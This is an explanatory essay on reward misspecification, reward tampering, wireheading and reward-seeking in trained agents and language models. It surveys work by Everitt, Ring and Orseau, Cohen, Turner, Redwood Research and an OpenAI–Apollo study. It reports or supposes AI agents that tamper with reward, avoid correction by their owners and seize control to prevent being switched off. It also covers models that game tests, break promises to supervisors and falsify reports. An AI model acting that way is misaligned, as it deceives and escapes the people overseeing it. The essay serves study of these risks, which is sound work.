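A reward function can go wrong when it rewards a means as if it were an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health. In the second case, an assistant that counts vegetables as good in themselves treats her instrumental desire as an ultimate one.

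They show how badly this can turn out with a three-state example, in which we can treat the states as the robot's camp, the rough ground and the viewpoint. The robot can move on or stay put, but at the camp an attempt to move rarely succeeds. Suppose bad weather lets only one attempt in a hundred succeed. Crossing the rough ground takes one step and gives a reward of −1. The viewpoint gives a reward of 20, and the robot then returns to the camp. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

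Now suppose the designer sees that crossing the rough ground is a step towards the viewpoint, and changes the reward there from −1 to +1. A round trip would then earn 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. But the robot can earn 1 per step by staying on the rough ground, so it never reaches the viewpoint. Under the original reward, it would get −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

Designers may make this mistake on purpose to speed up learning, because an agent rewarded for intermediate steps learns sooner that it is on the right track. The mistake can also happen when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But someone who sees the robot reach the rough ground may prefer that clip because they know that the viewpoint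 comes next.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips in this way and each clip shows a single step, then with enough data the algorithm learns the *value* of each state, plus a constant, instead of its reward. With longer clips it learns a mixture of the two. In the simplest case, the learned reward is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. In the three-state example, even a small β leaves the robot stuck on the rough ground, provided that the viewpoint's reward is large enough and chances to leave the camp are rare enough.

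The proof covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit but an agent can easily stay in a state that only leads to it. They also think a learned reward in a real system is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Goal-conditioned agents can fail too, because a designer who infers the target from people's choices might set the rough ground as the robot's target.

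## Would a reward maximiser take the reward and skip the task?

The robot that stays on the rough ground earns a reward that its designer put there. This is *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn high reward without changing the process that produces the reward. A more capable robot might change that process, for example by editing the program that calculates its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this *reward tampering* in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. An older name, wireheading, comes from a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats neglected their food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

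The theory of reward tampering starts from an ideal agent that works out which actions will bring it the most reward and takes them. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the delusion box, that lets an agent choose its own observations. At each step, the agent writes a small program, and the box runs it on data from the world, such as a camera image, before the agent receives the data. The box resembles Nozick's experience machine, though the argument doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Ring and Orseau consider four types of agent and ask which would use the box.

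A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it isn't sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent would get without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying is worth at most

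P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

because a world without a box might happen to give full reward. The agent will use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, it has to be about 67 per cent sure.

A goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing for anything else, may also choose the box over the task. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern of observations, so if the robot's goal is to see the view from the viewpoint, a fake image satisfies the definition as well as the view does. Each step of delay halves the utility, so the agent prefers to reach its goal quickly. If the journey takes five steps and the box can show the right images in two, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2²⁻⁵, or one in eight. A goal-conditioned robot has the same weakness if its software decides from the camera image whether it has arrived.

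A prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, would use the box to show itself something monotonous. A knowledge-seeking agent instead looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it won't use the box all the time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this holds only if the box can't produce truly random observations, since the agent couldn't predict those.

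Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But a robot that seeks only knowledge is of little use to someone who wants a photograph.

They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward agent either keeps its code or turns into a program that does nothing and sets the reward to 0. Its best policy is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still watch for danger while it uses the box, because it has to fake only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't, because they have to replace the rest of what they observe.

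### Scoring the world instead of the signal

In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed a design he called an observation-utility maximiser. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, an ordinary reward learner treats its reward as the output of a black box and tries to predict that output. Dewey's agent instead uses its own utility function to score its possible futures. The function can take account of the agent's whole history, including its actions, so it can give a low score to any future in which the agent programs a delusion box.

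Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the function could reward the agent only for acting in that way. However, programming the behaviour directly would usually be easier, so the result is of little practical help.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from that model. He takes the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can see. Watching a film changes his beliefs about the story but not about his dogs.

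Suppose being at the viewpoint is worth 1 to our robot, and being anywhere else is worth 0. The robot could tape a picture of the view over its lens. Its camera image would look right, but the robot would remember the tape, so its model might give only a 1 per cent chance that it was at the viewpoint. The utility would be

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

If setting out gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving, that is worth 0.9, so it sets out.

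Model-based utility functions are difficult to specify because the designer has to do so before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests using descriptions or pictures that the agent can match to parts of the model, but admits that they may match nothing. He supports his claim about self-delusion with two examples, not a general proof. The method also needs an accurate model, although *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

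### One choice under three rules

Even an agent with a good model of the world may be able to change the function it uses to score that world. Suppose a robot's reward function gives 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can finish the task, or it can rewrite the function to give 10 whatever happens and leave the task undone. A robot that maximises the reward it receives compares

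finish: old function (task done) = 1

rewrite: new function (task undone) = 10

and rewrites the function. With γ at 0.9, it would do this even if the 10 came 21 steps later than the 1, since 10 × 0.9²¹ is about 1.09. With γ at 0.5, it would accept a delay of only three steps.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should use its *present* reward function to score every future it considers, including futures in which it would have a different function. The robot then compares

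finish: old function (task done) = 1

rewrite: old function (task undone) = 0

and finishes the task. It may correctly predict that rewriting the function would bring it a reward of 10, but that number plays no part in its decision. The woman who refuses a pill that would make her believe she had provided for her grandchildren chooses in a similar way, because she judges the result by what she wants now.

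This rule doesn't prevent the robot from faking the evidence. If the present function scores camera images, a fake image of the finished task gets the same score of 1 as a real one, and the robot will choose the fake if it takes less time. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend combining the present reward function with Hibbard's method, so that the robot scores what it believes about the world instead of camera images.

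| What the robot adds up | Finish the task | Rewrite the function | Fake the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Present function, applied to images | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Present function, applied to beliefs about the world | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### An agent that protects a mistake

An agent that judges everything by its present reward function may have a reason to resist correction if that function is wrong. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will generally try to preserve their goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones.

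Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The owner wants diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the owner, the owner corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both rocks and diamonds count as +1 and then collects both.

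An agent that uses its present reward function may foresee that it would stop collecting rocks after a correction, so it avoids the owner, leaves the squares alone and keeps collecting rocks. The designer can prevent this by making the agent plan as if it would always act on its present function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the owner or to seek a correction. In the example, the owner corrects it and it collects diamonds. One disadvantage is that the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

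These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or machines can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the function scores only the state of the world. If it also rewarded the agent for having a particular reward function later, the agent could have a reason to change its function or keep it.

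The designer could also tell the agent that the function its owner *intends* is unknown, and that her corrections are evidence about it. The agent then has a reason to visit her and learn more. But it might interrogate her by force to learn faster, and it may misread her corrections if the designer has wrongly described how they relate to what she wants. *Embedded Agency* raises the similar problem that an agent serving human preferences might give people a drug that makes those preferences easier to satisfy.

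### Uncertainty about where reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent pursues the reward signal it receives. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an advanced agent could come to pursue that signal even if it started out unsure what its reward depended on.

In their main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent might suppose that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera reads. Both theories fit the evidence so far, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the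 paper, so it will reject the theory about the box and try to maximise the number the camera reads.

A person who noticed this would probably switch the agent off. In Cohen's view, the best long-term plan for the agent is therefore to take control of the camera and make sure that nobody can ever interfere. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the same example and claims that the result extends to other settings under "a handful of plausible assumptions". In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists six:

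1. The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the theory about the box as far more plausible than the theory about the camera.
4. Testing the theories costs it little.
5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
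6. It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The podcast's hosts question whether a trained agent needs any theory about reward, citing the researcher Alex Turner's argument that such agents do not aim at reward. Cohen accepts that an agent may do a narrow task well without such a theory. But he argues that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. He also doubts that any agent could get far more reward than people can without trying to get it.

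Rational planning isn't inevitable either. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan in this way, and he thinks it could be safe. But he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do plan this way, unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

Whether the agent takes the camera theory seriously depends on its task. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess, so the program would probably never consider the second theory. A host suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the rewards it sees at those times don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer theory, in which its reward is what the camera sees except at those times. Enough training of this kind might make the camera theory too complicated to consider, and he would like people to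 study that.

Testing is worthwhile only for an agent with enough time to use the result. Suppose a test loses the agent 1 unit of reward and has an even chance of letting it earn an extra 0.1 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.05 per step, which makes up for the lost reward after 20 steps. An agent that maximises only its next five rewards would therefore skip the test.

The hosts doubt that an agent could get lasting control, partly because large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. They also suggest that equally capable agents might hold each other back. Cohen answers that the agents could agree to secure maximum reward for all of them, which would leave only humans worse off. If designers gave two agents opposite goals to prevent such a deal, he thinks the balance would last only until one gained an advantage. These replies assume that every agent would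 tamper if it could. They also depend on guesses about how much an advanced agent could do, which makes this the most speculative part of the argument.

The step from the test to the new goal also depends on what the agent takes its reward to be. An agent that treated the camera's number as evidence of how good the world is would learn from the paper that the camera can mislead it. It would have no more reason to pursue the number than a walker looking for a village has to follow a signpost she knows has been turned round. Cohen defines reward as whatever a reinforcement-learning agent has to maximise, so his agent would learn that the camera's number is what it has to maximise. Both agents would predict the same number after the test, but only Cohen's would have a reason to keep the paper there.

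### From an ideal agent to a trained network

An agent that by definition maximises the reward it receives will tamper with that reward if it can do so easily and expects to get away with it, unless doing the task yields at least as much reward. Everitt and colleagues show that this follows from what the agent maximises and not from intelligence as such, because an equally capable agent with a different rule for choosing actions may have no reason to tamper.

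Many trained networks apply neither rule and just follow a policy shaped by earlier rewards. To apply the argument to a network, we would need evidence that it predicts the reward it will receive and that this prediction guides its choices. A network that never tampered with its reward during training was never rewarded for doing so, and would have to work out from other knowledge that tampering would increase its reward.

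The network must also be able to reach the process that produces its reward while the reward still affects it. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that keeps learning from reward as it works, but designers often collect the data first and train the network afterwards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to such training in some form, but leave the details to later work.

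## Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Engineers train networks with reward because it makes rewarded behaviour more common. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a network trained well this way isn't necessarily trying to get reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person who was a reward optimiser would rather have the reward signal that pizza produces than the pizza. An agent can meet Turner's definition without explicitly representing reward.

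Turner's argument applies to *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Engineers commonly use these methods to train language models.

### Where reward enters the calculation

Suppose a network in situation s takes action a with probability π(a|s), which depends on the network's parameters. If each action a brings a reward R(a), the expected reward is

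J = Σ π(a|s) R(a)

Training changes the parameters in the direction that raises J. That direction is the gradient, written ∇J, which lists how steeply J rises with each parameter. The parameters affect how likely each action is but not how much it pays, so

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a|s)

The slope of log x is 1/x, which means that ∇π equals π times ∇log π. Therefore

∇J = Σ π(a|s) R(a) ∇log π(a|s)

This is an average over the actions the network takes. The training program can estimate it by letting the network act, then changing the parameters after each action by

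learning rate × R(a) × ∇log π(a|s)

The last factor is the change that would make the action more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier on that change. In a task with several steps, the return from the current step onwards replaces R(a). Programs usually also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that worse-than-average actions become less likely.

Suppose the robot at the camp has a single parameter, the log-odds of crossing the rough ground, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that it crosses. Crossing earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0. With p at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, one crossing raises the log-odds by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and p rises to 0.56. After many crossings, the robot almost always crosses. If its owner then stops both the training and the reward, it will keep crossing, because it has no information about reward. In this respect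 it resembles a rat that presses a lever out of habit.

The formula doesn't rule out a network coming to pursue reward. A network might contain a calculation that predicts reward, and training would strengthen that calculation if it led to rewarded actions. But the training method works just as well without such a calculation. Garson similarly says that pleasure maintains our desires without being what they are for.

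### Why press the button?

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would mainly make it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why the AI would want that, when its past rewards have strengthened thoughts about rubbish and not about reward. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" sounds like something any agent would want.

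An AI that plans ahead to get rubbish into bins may even avoid the button for the reason Omohundro gave, since pressing the button would turn it into an AI that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't try to stimulate their own reward systems directly. The argument assumes that the AI cares about rubbish before it discovers the button.

A common objection is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, so it should favour those that try to get it. Turner replies that evolution selected for spreading one's genes, yet people mostly want other things. He also points out that training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. This is a good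 argument that selection doesn't settle the question, but an agent might still learn to pursue reward.

Another objection is based on proofs that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest return. If pressing the button brings the most reward, an agent trained with such a method will eventually learn to press it. These proofs typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner answers that a real agent doesn't explore so thoroughly, just as people don't have to try cocaine just because it would be rewarding.

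### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

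The agent sometimes touched the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a program that made random moves to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

Another test by Langosco and colleagues makes it unlikely that the agent wanted reward and wrongly expected to find it at the end of the level. Their training method used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted the return and helped to train the actor. The critic predicted the highest return when the character was beside the end wall, and seeing a coin made no noticeable difference to its prediction. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. If the actor sought the highest predicted return, it should have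 stopped at the wall or come back to it. Each of the 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor was not pursuing the coin or the reward that the critic predicted.

In a related game, the agent needed keys to open chests and got reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The agent resembles the runner who started running to lose weight and ended up wanting to run for its own sake.

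When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to go for coins anywhere. But an agent that goes for the coin may not be pursuing reward. To test this, we would need levels in which the coin brings no reward and the agent can find this out.

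The CoinRun agent could hardly have formed a concept of reward, because it chose its moves based on what was on the screen and had no memory for recording past rewards. The experiments show that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, but they don't show what a network with a concept of reward would do.

### Agents that plan for reward

Turner's argument applies less well to agents that plan. The return maximiser chooses by predicted reward because its designer wrote that rule.

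Critics add that a network may learn to choose this way even when its designer didn't write the rule. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. One gives a reward on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent, and the two rates occasionally swap. A network with no information about past rewards can only learn to prefer one lever, so after a swap it keeps pulling the wrong one until further training changes its parameters.

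A network that receives its recent actions and rewards as input can learn to change levers after a run of failures, with no further training. If the chance that the levers have just swapped is 2 per cent, then the odds in favour of a swap after three failures in a row are

(0.02/0.98) × (0.8/0.2)³ ≈ 1.3

so the other lever is now the better bet. After two failures the odds are only 0.33. Policy-gradient training will favour a network that behaves as if it did this calculation, although the training formula contains no such calculation.

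There is also evidence that networks can learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent seems to form plans internally, check whether they are feasible, and change them when they conflict, although its training method includes no planning procedure.

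These examples weaken any argument that infers what a network does from how it was trained. But they don't show that the networks want reward for its own sake. The Sokoban agent's plans are about where to move itself and the boxes. The lever-pulling agent uses reward as evidence, but its task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so we can't separate the task from the reward.

### What language models know before training

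Turner originally argued, in part, that an agent would come to care about other things before it understood what reward was. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent has them, and he assumed that an untrained agent has none. People likewise come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

Turner later withdrew this argument for language models. They learn from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, some of which explains what reward is and how AI systems might pursue it. A model's reasoning may therefore include the thought "the grader will probably reward this" in its first practice task. If that thought leads to a rewarded answer, training can strengthen it. In 2022, Turner had noted that he hadn't yet analysed how starting from a language model would affect his argument.

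He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. One further reason is that models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may do the same if they see themselves as clever AIs. Another is that developers could probably produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritise reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning by itself will not turn a model into a reward optimiser.

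### Cheating without wanting reward

Language models sometimes cheat on tasks, and many people have taken this as evidence against Turner. He thinks this is a mistake caused partly by the phrase "reward hacking", which covers two different things. One is specification gaming. For example, a model that has to write a program may write the answers to the tests into it instead of solving the problem. The other is reward optimisation, in which a model acts for the sake of the reward itself. Reward tampering would be an extreme example, but a model that solves the problem honestly is also optimising reward if it does so only for the reward.

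We would expect specification gaming on Turner's account. If writing in the answers earned reward in the past, training made it more likely, whether or not the model was thinking about reward. The robot that stays on the rough ground to collect 1 per step may also have learned to do so without any idea of reward. However, a model that did want reward would cheat in the same situations, so we can't tell from the cheating which kind of model we have.

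### Different motives, the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, a way to predict which motives a trained AI will have. It focuses on which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training preserve those patterns. Several very different motives can lead to such actions equally well.

Suppose automatic tests grade the programs a model writes, and one faulty test rejects every correct program. The model can then get full reward only by hard-coding the answer that test expects. A model that only wanted to write good programs would get less than full reward, although it would do as well as any other model if all the tests were sound.

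Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motives that earn the most reward into three kinds. A *fitness-seeker* wants to do well in training, or something closely connected to that, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants to do well in training as a means to a long-term goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, that together happen to earn the most reward.

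There are also several kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants reward for the whole episode (the set of actions that share a reward). Another wants return on its current action. A third wants to influence how the model behaves once people are using it, and will give up reward if necessary. The table shows how these motives could lead to different choices if the model could set its own reward to the maximum, but knew that its developers would then withdraw the model.

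| What the model pursues | Why it writes in the expected answer | Does it set its own reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of narrower aims | It aims to make tests pass | Probably not |
| Reward for the episode | This raises the reward | Yes |
| Return on the current action | This raises the return | Yes, if this action's return rises |
| Influence after training | Training preserves what earns reward | No |
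| A long-term goal | It has to get through training first | No, if withdrawal would harm the goal |

Reward for the episode and return on the action usually favour the same choice, because developers typically give a language model one reward at the end. They can differ if rewards come at several steps. Suppose a model can get 1 now or 1.05 at the next step. Waiting gives more total reward, but with a discount factor γ of 0.9 its return is only 0.945, so a model that wants return takes the 1 now. Training also favours taking the 1, because it reinforces actions according to their return.

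Redwood Research gives two reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously. First, fitness-seekers have a single goal that applies to every task, so training can strengthen it in many situations. Second, they don't need the schemer's extra reasoning about why doing well serves some further goal. That reasoning might fade because it makes no difference in training. Redwood Research still calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Mallen has also stressed that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than training.

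### When the reward is equal

If two motives earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on which is more common to begin with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show this for a simple network that chooses between fixed policies. Each policy has a number, called a logit, and a policy with a higher logit has a larger share of the attempts. Policy-gradient training pushes each logit by

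share × (the policy's reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model succeeds from a wish to help in 6 per cent of attempts, succeeds from a wish for reward in 4 per cent, and fails in the other 90 per cent. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1 and each success earns 0.9 more than average. The push training gives each motive is its share of attempts multiplied by that 0.9, which is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for the wish to help and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for the wish for reward. The more common motive gets the stronger push, so its lead grows. By the time failures have fallen to 1 per cent, the wish to help accounts for more than 90 per cent of attempts and the wish for reward for less than 8 per cent. If the starting shares had been swapped, the wish for reward would have become the main motive.

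Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can select between policies in a real language model. They first taught a small model two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. As "Alice", it answered correctly if the question had the label A and refused if the label was B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. After this training, the model used each name about half the time. They then trained it with reward on A questions only. It began to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. On B questions its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. When they trained it on B questions instead, it came to answer mostly as Bob.

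The researchers built this model to contain two separate policies, and an ordinary model's motives may not be so clearly separate. But the experiment shows that reward can change which existing policy a model uses, with large effects on tasks outside the training.

A behaviour that earns less reward can dominate for a while if it starts out much more common. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a simulated model can do a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8 or cheat for a reward of 1. Cheating takes over if both start out equally common. If cheating starts out rare enough, honest work takes over first, but enough further training still replaces it with cheating. Real training also relies on a limited sample of attempts, so a few lucky early successes can determine which behaviour spreads.

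### Why varied tasks may favour reward-seeking

The online essay *Physics of RL* uses a similar model to examine when training will make reward-seeking common. It defines an attempt as reward-seeking if the agent thinks about getting reward and acts on that thought. Let p be the share of such attempts, and let the skill gap be their average reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. Thinking about the grader might increase reward, for example, if the grader checks something the instructions don't mention.

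We can work out the push on p with the robot's formula. A reward-seeking attempt with reward r₁ raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by r₁(1 − p), and any other attempt with reward r₂ lowers them by r₂p. These happen with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average push is

p × r₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) × r₂p = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

With a gap of 0.2, the push is about 0.002 when p is 0.01 and 0.05 when p is 0.5. Reward-seeking therefore spreads very slowly while it is rare, even if it works better. If the gap stays at 0.2 and the learning rate is 1, p takes about 540 units of training to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and about 5,060 units to reach 50 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

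The gap may not last that long, because the model also gets better at the task when it doesn't think about reward. If this improvement halves the gap every 50 units of training, p rises from 1 per cent to only about 1.2 per cent before the gap becomes negligible.

The result may be different if the model trains on many tasks at once. Suppose thinking about the grader carries over between tasks, so that each task also adds a tenth of its push to every other task, while ordinary skill helps only on the task where the model learned it. With n tasks, the push is 1 + 0.1(n − 1) times as large. It has to be about 7.5 times as large for p to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent before the gap closes, which takes 66 tasks. If p starts at 0.1 per cent, it takes about 690 tasks. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the number of tasks required also rises steadily as the initial share of reward-seeking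 falls.

Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022. If a model is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward, but only the maze task will strengthen what it knows about mazes. He added that training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the tasks.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that reward-seeking attempts earn more reward on average. If the graders reward exactly what the instructions ask for, this gap may be zero, and training then doesn't push towards reward-seeking at all. The second is about how well reward-seeking and ordinary skill each carry over from one task to another. If ordinary skill carried over as well as reward-seeking does in my example, the gap would close faster by the same factor as the push grew, and p would again stop at about 1.2 per cent, however many tasks there were.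 *Physics of RL* simulates tasks that differ from one another, and there the result holds as long as reward-seeking carries over no worse than ordinary skill. One commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably carries over well too.

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help reward-seeking attempts. An AI that thinks about the grader still has to solve the problem. Without that assumption, the gap would close more slowly and reward-seeking would spread more easily. On the other hand, the model ignores the extra reasoning needed to think about reward, which could matter if developers penalise long reasoning. The essay proposes testing this on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the initial share of reward-seeking, then checking whether adding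 tasks has the predicted effect.

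## What do tests on language models show about what they pursue?

Suppose a grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, gives high marks to programs that work. A model that wants to write working programs will write them. So will a reward-seeker, which acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. We can't tell the two apart by looking at their programs. Cheating doesn't show which kind a model is either, since a model can cheat without seeking reward.

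Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning mentions reward. Turner warns that these mentions are ambiguous, because a model may use "reward" loosely for doing well, imitate what its training text contains about AIs, or treat reward as a means to another goal. A model would contradict his view only if it wanted reward for its own sake. A model may also act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

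A better test is to change what the model *believes* the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In the programming language Python, text can go in single or double quotation marks, and the program works the same either way. To find out whose preference a model follows, the researchers make two copies of it. They train the first copy on about 9,000 invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, in which an OpenAI grader rewards double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers compare them:

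gap = share of copy 1's programs with double quotes − share of copy 2's

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the leadership. If the model uses one kind of quotation mark out of habit, the gap is about zero. The test works like Dickinson's experiments, in which rats that were away from the lever learned that sugar water had become disgusting. The models likewise learn about the grader before the test, without being rewarded for using either kind of quotation mark.

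The documents need to include a second authority because a model may infer what one authority wants from what another wants. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model taught only that the grader likes double quotes might use them because it thought users would like them too.

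Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. In one run, a model treated the stated preference as a trap. In another, it sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker gave the answer we would expect from a model that cared about users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description.

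To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers think they had trained this version less thoroughly, and the original model already favoured the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore probably more reliable than its exact size.

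### Keeping a promise

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the later checkpoints followed the grader's preferred coding style more than the earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the style favoured by the users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the degree to which the checkpoints favoured one over the other changed much less over training. The later checkpoints had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to what they had learned from the documents. The increase was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others.

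Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model has to edit a file to finish a programming job, but it can get access to the editing tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

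| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint. A similar pattern appeared in a task where a model has to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

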